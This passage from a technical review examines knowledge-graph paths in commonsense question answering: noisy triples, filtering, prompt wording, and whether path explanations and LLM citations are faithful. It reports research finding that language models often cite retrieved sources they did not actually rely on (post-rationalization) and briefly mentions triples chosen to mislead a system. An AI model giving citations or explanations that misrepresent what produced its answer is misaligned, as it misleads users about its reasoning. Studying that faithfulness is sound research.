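The order of the triples made no measurable difference, as scores with the chain first were within 0.006 of scores with all the triples shuffled. Differences by prompt length were within chance on the 77 questions common to all the groups, where the scores were 0.752 for the chain alone, 0.737 for 25 triples and 0.730 for 50. Without that restriction, prompts with only the chain scored 0.591 and those with 25 triples scored 0.737, but the program had skipped questions whose subgraphs were too small, which left easier questions in the 25-triple group.

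These findings seem to contradict the ConceptNet test, where unrelated triples cost Llama 2-Chat about three points. The designs differ in three ways that could explain it:

- Canedo's prompts always contained the chain along with the irrelevant triples. The unrelated ConceptNet triples were the only ones in the prompt.
- Canedo's models date from 2025 and early 2026 and are much stronger than Llama 2-Chat.
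- Most of the factual questions need a specific name or date from the chain. The commonsense questions list the answer among the options, and the model may already know it, so extra text has more chance to do harm than good.

The effect also depends on which wrong triples are used. Canedo cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which triples chosen to mislead a system called RoG lowered its score from 70% to 38%. Canedo's own replacement triples came from unrelated questions, so they rarely competed with the right answer.

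Commonsense retrieval is somewhere between these two cases. Nobody picks ConceptNet paths to deceive the model, but CommonsenseQA's wrong options are mostly neighbours of the question concept. For example, the triple that puts a glue stick in a classroom is true and on topic, but it supports the wrong answer. Canedo's results therefore probably understate how much such paths could mislead a model, and they can't settle the question for ConceptNet.

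Models also differ in how they react when every triple is wrong. When both models were allowed to use their own knowledge, GPT-5 scored 0.387 with another question's graph and 0.334 with no graph, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 with the wrong graph. The prompts with and without a graph were worded differently, which may explain some of the change, but not why the models moved in opposite directions.

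### Filtering triples with a language model

One remedy is to delete unreliable triples from the graph. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for graphs that language models have built from documents. A language model gives each triple a reliability score, and the program deletes those below 0.2. It also merges concepts that mean the same thing, such as "LLMs" and "Large Language Models", until the graph has 40% fewer concepts.

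They tested the cleaned graphs with four question-answering systems and four sets of documents. Another language model compared the answers from the original and cleaned graphs and picked the better one. The cleaned graph won between 50.0% and 58.4% of the overall comparisons, where 50% is a tie. Leaving out either merging or triple deletion made the results worse, and merging contributed more. These win rates measure preferences between long answers, not accuracy, and don't show how many true triples the filter deleted.

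*Beyond Questions* (2026) gives a rough idea of that loss, though it used an automated judge to grade facts, not to filter them. In a check on 7,479 triples taken from Wikipedia, the judge confirmed 91.5%. It accepted only 2.2% of triples whose last part had been replaced with one from another entry.

Used as a filter, this judge would remove nearly all the false triples but also 8.5% of the true ones. The loss is larger for paths, because removing one link breaks the whole path. If the errors are independent, the filter would break about 16% of true two-hop paths (1 − 0.915²) and 23% of true three-hop paths (1 − 0.915³).

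Whether filtering is worth it depends on how much harm the bad triples do. In Canedo's experiments, irrelevant triples did no harm, but losing the chain removed almost all of the benefit, so filtering would probably lower the score. It might help a model like Llama 2-Chat, which does worse when given unrelated triples. Commonsense triples may also be harder to judge than Wikipedia facts, because many are true only usually or in some places. A filter for truth would also leave the path from *glue stick* to *classroom* in the prompt, because its triples are true.

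Limiting the number of triples has a similar drawback. The six-triple limit that worked best in MAGIC-VQA removes noise, but it also removes any useful triple that the retriever ranks below sixth.

### Telling the model how far to trust the paths

Another remedy is an instruction in the prompt, which leaves bad paths in place but affects how the model responds to them. Canedo's strict and free prompts, which differ in whether the models may use their own knowledge, give some evidence of this effect.

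The strict prompt does much worse when the facts are wrong, as the earlier scores with another question's graph showed. It has no instruction for facts that don't fit the question, and the models rarely answered correctly from memory.

When the retrieved facts are correct, the experiment can't show which prompt is better. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, and the scoring program could not reliably read free-form answers. The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the free one when the program used a backup method to read those answers, and 0.039 higher when it didn't. Both differences were statistically significant, so which prompt scores higher depends on the scoring method, and more data would not resolve this.

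A correct graph may also fail to help models that are allowed to use outside knowledge. On 12 questions that needed four hops, such models scored 0.545 without a graph and 0.425 with one. This is weak evidence of harm, because only four of those questions had their answer in the graph and the two prompts again differed in wording.

Prompting the models to reason more carefully lowered their scores. When they had to list their evidence before answering, they cited real triples slightly more often, but their score fell by 0.021. Telling them to think step by step, following one link at a time, lowered scores by 0.020 on two-hop questions and 0.043 on three-hop questions.

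The free prompt looks safer for commonsense questions, because current models already know most of the facts and ConceptNet often returns paths to wrong options. However, Canedo's experiments did not include such questions. A direct test would give a model the same ConceptNet paths under both prompts, require the same answer format, and count how many questions the model gains and loses with each prompt.

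## Paths as explanations of an answer

A system that retrieves a path can also show it to the user as an explanation. For the glue-stick question, it might answer "office" and show the path from *adult* through *work* to *office*. Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, judge such explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the facts the model used to choose its answer, and plausible if people find it convincing.

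A path can be a plausible explanation of an answer without being a faithful one. Suppose the text encoder already scores "office" far above the other options, and replacing the subgraph with one about crabs doesn't change the answer. The path through *work* still seems to explain the answer, but it had no effect on it.

A path can also be faithful without being plausible. Suppose a system answers "classroom" and shows this path:

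glue stick → RelatedTo → stick → RelatedTo → ruler → AtLocation → classroom

A path is faithful if deleting it changes the answer, even if no reader would accept it as an explanation, as when a path gives rulers as the reason adults use glue in classrooms. Aglionby and Teufel point out that such a path is useful to developers because it signals that something in the model may need to change.

### Attention weights as explanations

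Lin and colleagues claimed that KagNet's attention scores make it transparent and its inferences trustworthy. MHGRN's path decoding relies on the same idea when it returns the path with the highest attention score. Yasunaga and colleagues extended the idea from single paths to subgraphs by starting at QA-GNN's context node and following the largest attention weights from node to node. In a question about a crab, this search reached *sea* and *ocean*, which connect *crab* to the option "salt water". In another question, the weights led from *elevator* and *basement* to *building*, and then to the model's answer, "office building".

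The best evidence in the QA-GNN paper that attention weights explain the model's answers is a question about a round brush that is not used for hair. In the first layer, the context node spread its attention over the question's concepts. By the last layer, it attended strongly to *round brush* and weakly to *hair*. When "not" was deleted, it attended strongly to *hair*. The weights therefore changed with the wording much as a careful reader would expect. But the context node starts from RoBERTa's vector for the question and option, which may already reflect the negation, so the weights could be a by-product of a decision RoBERTa has already made.

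Reading the highlighted links as the reason for an answer takes four assumptions, and each is open to objection.

A path from the graph encoder can fully explain an answer only if the graph encoder decides that answer. In MHGRN and QA-GNN, the text vector also goes straight into the final scoring network, so the model can choose an option without using the graph. RoBERTa-large alone answers more than two thirds of the in-house test questions correctly. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that an explanation taken only from the graph encoder must be incomplete, because it leaves out whatever the text encoder contributed.

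Attention weights explain an answer only if they measure influence on its score. As with MHGRN's path decoding, the largest weight need not have the largest effect. QA-GNN's weights also divide up the information that each node sends, so a weight of 0.9 from *sea* to *salt water* means that *sea* sends most of its information to *salt water*. *Salt water* may still get most of its information from other nodes. Aglionby and Teufel recommend replacing attention with methods designed for faithfulness, such as GraphMask.

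For a path to explain an answer, the model has to use the same information in the path that the reader does. MHGRN's formulas leave out the names of the concepts in the middle of a path, so a reader may be persuaded most by a concept, such as *classroom*, that played no role in the model's answer.

Finally, for a few links to explain an answer, they have to account for most of the graph's effect. If a subgraph has 40 paths and the top one has 8% of the weight, showing only that path leaves out the other 92%. Showing more links, as Yasunaga and colleagues do, makes the explanation more complete but harder to read.

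Arguably, a path can still help explain an answer when it is only part of the reason for it. Aglionby and Teufel accept that faithfulness comes in degrees, so the quantity to measure is how much the graph contributes to the answer.

### How people rate the paths

Raman and colleagues tested plausibility with MHGRN. They sampled 30 test questions each from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA that the model had answered correctly, and used path decoding to find the top-scoring path for each option. Three people rated every path from 0 to 1 for readability (whether it makes sense) and usability (whether it is relevant to the question and option), with the majority deciding each score. They also rated paths from a graph whose relations the learned replacement method had changed.

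| Graph | CommonsenseQA, readability | CommonsenseQA, usability | OpenBookQA, readability | OpenBookQA, usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Relations changed | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Raters found few of the original paths relevant. Changing the relations clearly lowered only one of the four ratings, readability on OpenBookQA. The raters disagreed a lot, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

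One question concerns James, who chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The original path links *print* to *handwritten* through the relation Antonym, and the raters gave it full marks for readability. (The paper lists its usability as 2.0, which is impossible on this scale.) When the relation was changed to NotDesires, the path got 0 on both measures.

These ratings probably understate how good the paths would seem to a user. The raters saw the top path for every option, including the four wrong options in each five-option CommonsenseQA question, whereas a real system would show only the path to the option it chose. Annotators rated KEEP, the open-ended search system, much more favourably, accepting about 89% of the paths behind its correct answers. This may be because its language model favours links that read well after the question.

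### Testing whether the answer depends on the graph

Ratings can't show whether a model relied on a path. Aglionby and Teufel therefore shuffled the retrieved subgraphs across questions, so that a question about glue might come with a subgraph about crabs. They assumed that if a model relies mostly on its graph encoder, giving the encoder useless input should push accuracy down to chance. The closer accuracy falls to chance, the more faithful an explanation from the graph encoder can be. Chance is 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on OpenBookQA, although the paper uses 25% for both.

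They tested three versions of QA-GNN and MHGRN:

1. the original system
2. a version that no longer passes the text vector to the final scoring network
3. a version that also freezes RoBERTa-large, so that it can't learn the task.

They retrained each version for each condition with ten random seeds. The table shows average accuracy.

| System | CommonsenseQA, normal | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, normal | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
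|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, original | 70.26% | 69.72% | 62.98% | 65.24% |
| QA-GNN, no text vector at the end | 64.68% | 60.68% | 52.36% | 53.66% |
| QA-GNN, RoBERTa also frozen | 30.46% | 19.50% | 40.70% | 25.26% |
| MHGRN, original | 69.71% | 69.07% | 65.98% | 65.50% |
| MHGRN, no text vector at the end | 24.66% | 19.64% | 42.56% | 31.96% |
| MHGRN, RoBERTa also frozen | 24.45% | 19.76% | 41.04% | 36.00% |

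Shuffling made no significant difference to either original system. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that explanations from the graph encoders do not reflect how the whole model works.

Two details weaken this conclusion slightly. Because they retrained the models, the result shows that a system can learn to do equally well without a relevant graph, but not that a system trained on the right subgraphs ignores them. Raman and colleagues' frozen models did lose their gain on CommonsenseQA when the graph changed. The systems also had only a small gain to lose, since QA-GNN scored about three points lower here than in its own paper and only 1.6 points above the usual figure for RoBERTa-large alone.

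With shuffled subgraphs on CommonsenseQA, MHGRN scored close to chance once the text vector was removed from its final step. MHGRN otherwise uses the text only to weight paths, so the text encoder has no other way to pass on an answer. QA-GNN still scored 60.68% after the same change, because its context node carries the text vector into the graph. It fell to chance only when RoBERTa was frozen as well. By the same logic, Aglionby and Teufel expect GreaseLM's tighter mixing of text and graph to make explanations less faithful, even though it raises accuracy.

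The two changes that made QA-GNN's explanations more faithful lowered its accuracy by 39.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 22.3 on OpenBookQA. For MHGRN, the first change alone lowered accuracy by 45.1 and 23.4 points. Aglionby and Teufel attribute MHGRN's near-chance score on CommonsenseQA to subgraphs that hold little useful information. But the frozen QA-GNN scored 11 points higher with the right subgraphs than with shuffled ones, so the subgraphs must hold some useful information.

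The test also measures only how much the graph encoder matters as a whole. A model could depend entirely on its subgraph while the path with the most attention contributed nothing.

### Training the graph part to agree with the whole system

Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, tried to avoid this loss of accuracy. They first measured what they call fidelity, which is how often a trained system gives the same answer after its text encoder is detached and nothing else is changed.

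fidelity = (questions with the same answer) / (all questions)

They then trained the systems with an added objective, called LKDA, that aligns the graph part's predictions with those of the full model.

| System | CommonsenseQA, ordinary | CommonsenseQA, aligned | OpenBookQA, ordinary | OpenBookQA, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8% | 98.7% | 45.5% | 98.0% |
| GreaseLM | 40.7% | 98.0% | 62.7% | 99.6% |
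| MHGRN | 51.0% | 95.0% | 73.0% | 97.4% |

The paper's text gives QA-GNN's starting point on CommonsenseQA as 75.7%, but the reported 58.9-point rise matches a starting point of 39.8%. Alignment also raised accuracy, with QA-GNN gaining 9.6 points on OpenBookQA to reach 80.0%.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the graph's facts led to the answer. Training pushes the two parts to agree, so the graph part could learn to reproduce choices that the text encoder makes independently of those facts. A second test is therefore more informative, in which Zhai and Zubiaga blanked out concepts in order of attention weight and measured accuracy. With a tenth of the concepts blanked out, the original QA-GNN was about as accurate as before, while the aligned version had lost around ten points. Blanking out the most heavily weighted concepts also reduced the aligned version's accuracy more than blanking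 out random ones, so its attention does pick out concepts that matter more than average.

This evidence covers only concepts, though, and a path also has relations and an order. Zhai and Zubiaga did not ask people to judge the explanations, and they name user studies as future work. Their comparison with Aglionby and Teufel's frozen models is also doubtful, because three of the four test figures they list as fidelity are identical to those models' accuracy.

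Faithful explanations may still look strange to people. *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from the University of Cambridge, compares faithful explanations from two models with minimal ones that people built for school science questions. The average graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other, was 0.81 on a normalised scale where 0 means identical graphs. The models evidently used different facts from the ones people chose. But the annotators often disagreed about which facts were necessary (kappa 0.34), so a model's explanation will inevitably differ somewhat from any single human one.

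### Paths that a large language model cites

When a prompt includes triples, the user can ask the large language model to cite the ones it used. The citations then serve as an explanation of the answer, as attention weights do in KagNet.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can give that answer without using the retrieved documents, then cite one that supports it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and report it for up to 57% of citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the causal link a critical but unverified assumption.

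Common measures don't test whether a path caused the answer. Canedo's "evidence faithfulness" score, which averaged 0.85, is the share of cited triples that appear in the prompt. A triple that the model copied after settling on its answer would still count. Higher accuracy also didn't always come with a higher score. Of seven formats, Turtle, a standard notation for triples, gave the most accurate answers but the lowest evidence faithfulness, at 0.796.

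Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the citations themselves, using text passages and models with 7 billion parameters:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for every sentence.
2. A program copies four words from one sentence of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again, with the original source still in the prompt.
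4. The program checks whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the program added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. The untrained base model switched its citation for 14.0% of claims on one set of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two others, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions trained by reinforcement learning to answer correctly did no better overall.

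Khan and Bhuyan also show that such rates can easily mislead. When they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it cited that passage every time, so planting had not caused those citations. Wallat and colleagues reported rates without this control, so their 57% may be too high. The test also shows only that citations can follow matching words. It doesn't involve removing the cited passage to see whether the answer depended on it.

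In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) deleted one concept, one relation or one whole link from a path retrieved from a medical graph, then checked whether the model's answer changed. Removing a whole link had the largest effect in 57 of 128 cases on one set of exam questions and in 23 of 37 on another. These counts compare the three kinds of removal and don't measure how often an answer depended on its path.

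Their worked example suggests caution. When asked how to classify a baby's lung condition, the model wrongly chose "an association". Deleting the path's middle concept changed the answer to the correct one, "a sequence", and so did deleting only the label of the second link. Deleting that whole link, label included, left the answer wrong. This difference suggests that the model was partly reacting to the broken text.

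Replacing a fact with a false one gives clearer results. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) changed a relation or object in the graph and measured how often this led to a wrong answer that the system's checks missed. It happened on 97.9% of the affected questions in CLUTRR, a dataset about family relationships in made-up stories, and on 41.1% and 43.1% of those in two datasets about real-world facts. The answers to the family questions clearly depended on the path, since a model can't know an invented family from training.

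Commonsense questions are harder to test this way. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts answers by whether they come entirely from the graph, partly from it, or from the model's memory. At best, the answer "office" would come partly from the graph. The path can show that adults work and that people use offices for work, but the model has to add that working adults use glue sticks there.

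If the model's parameters also encode the facts in a path, deleting the path may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used it. A test that records only the final answer would then wrongly count the path as irrelevant. Measuring how far the probability of the original answer falls when a path is removed, as SalKG does, could detect a smaller contribution.
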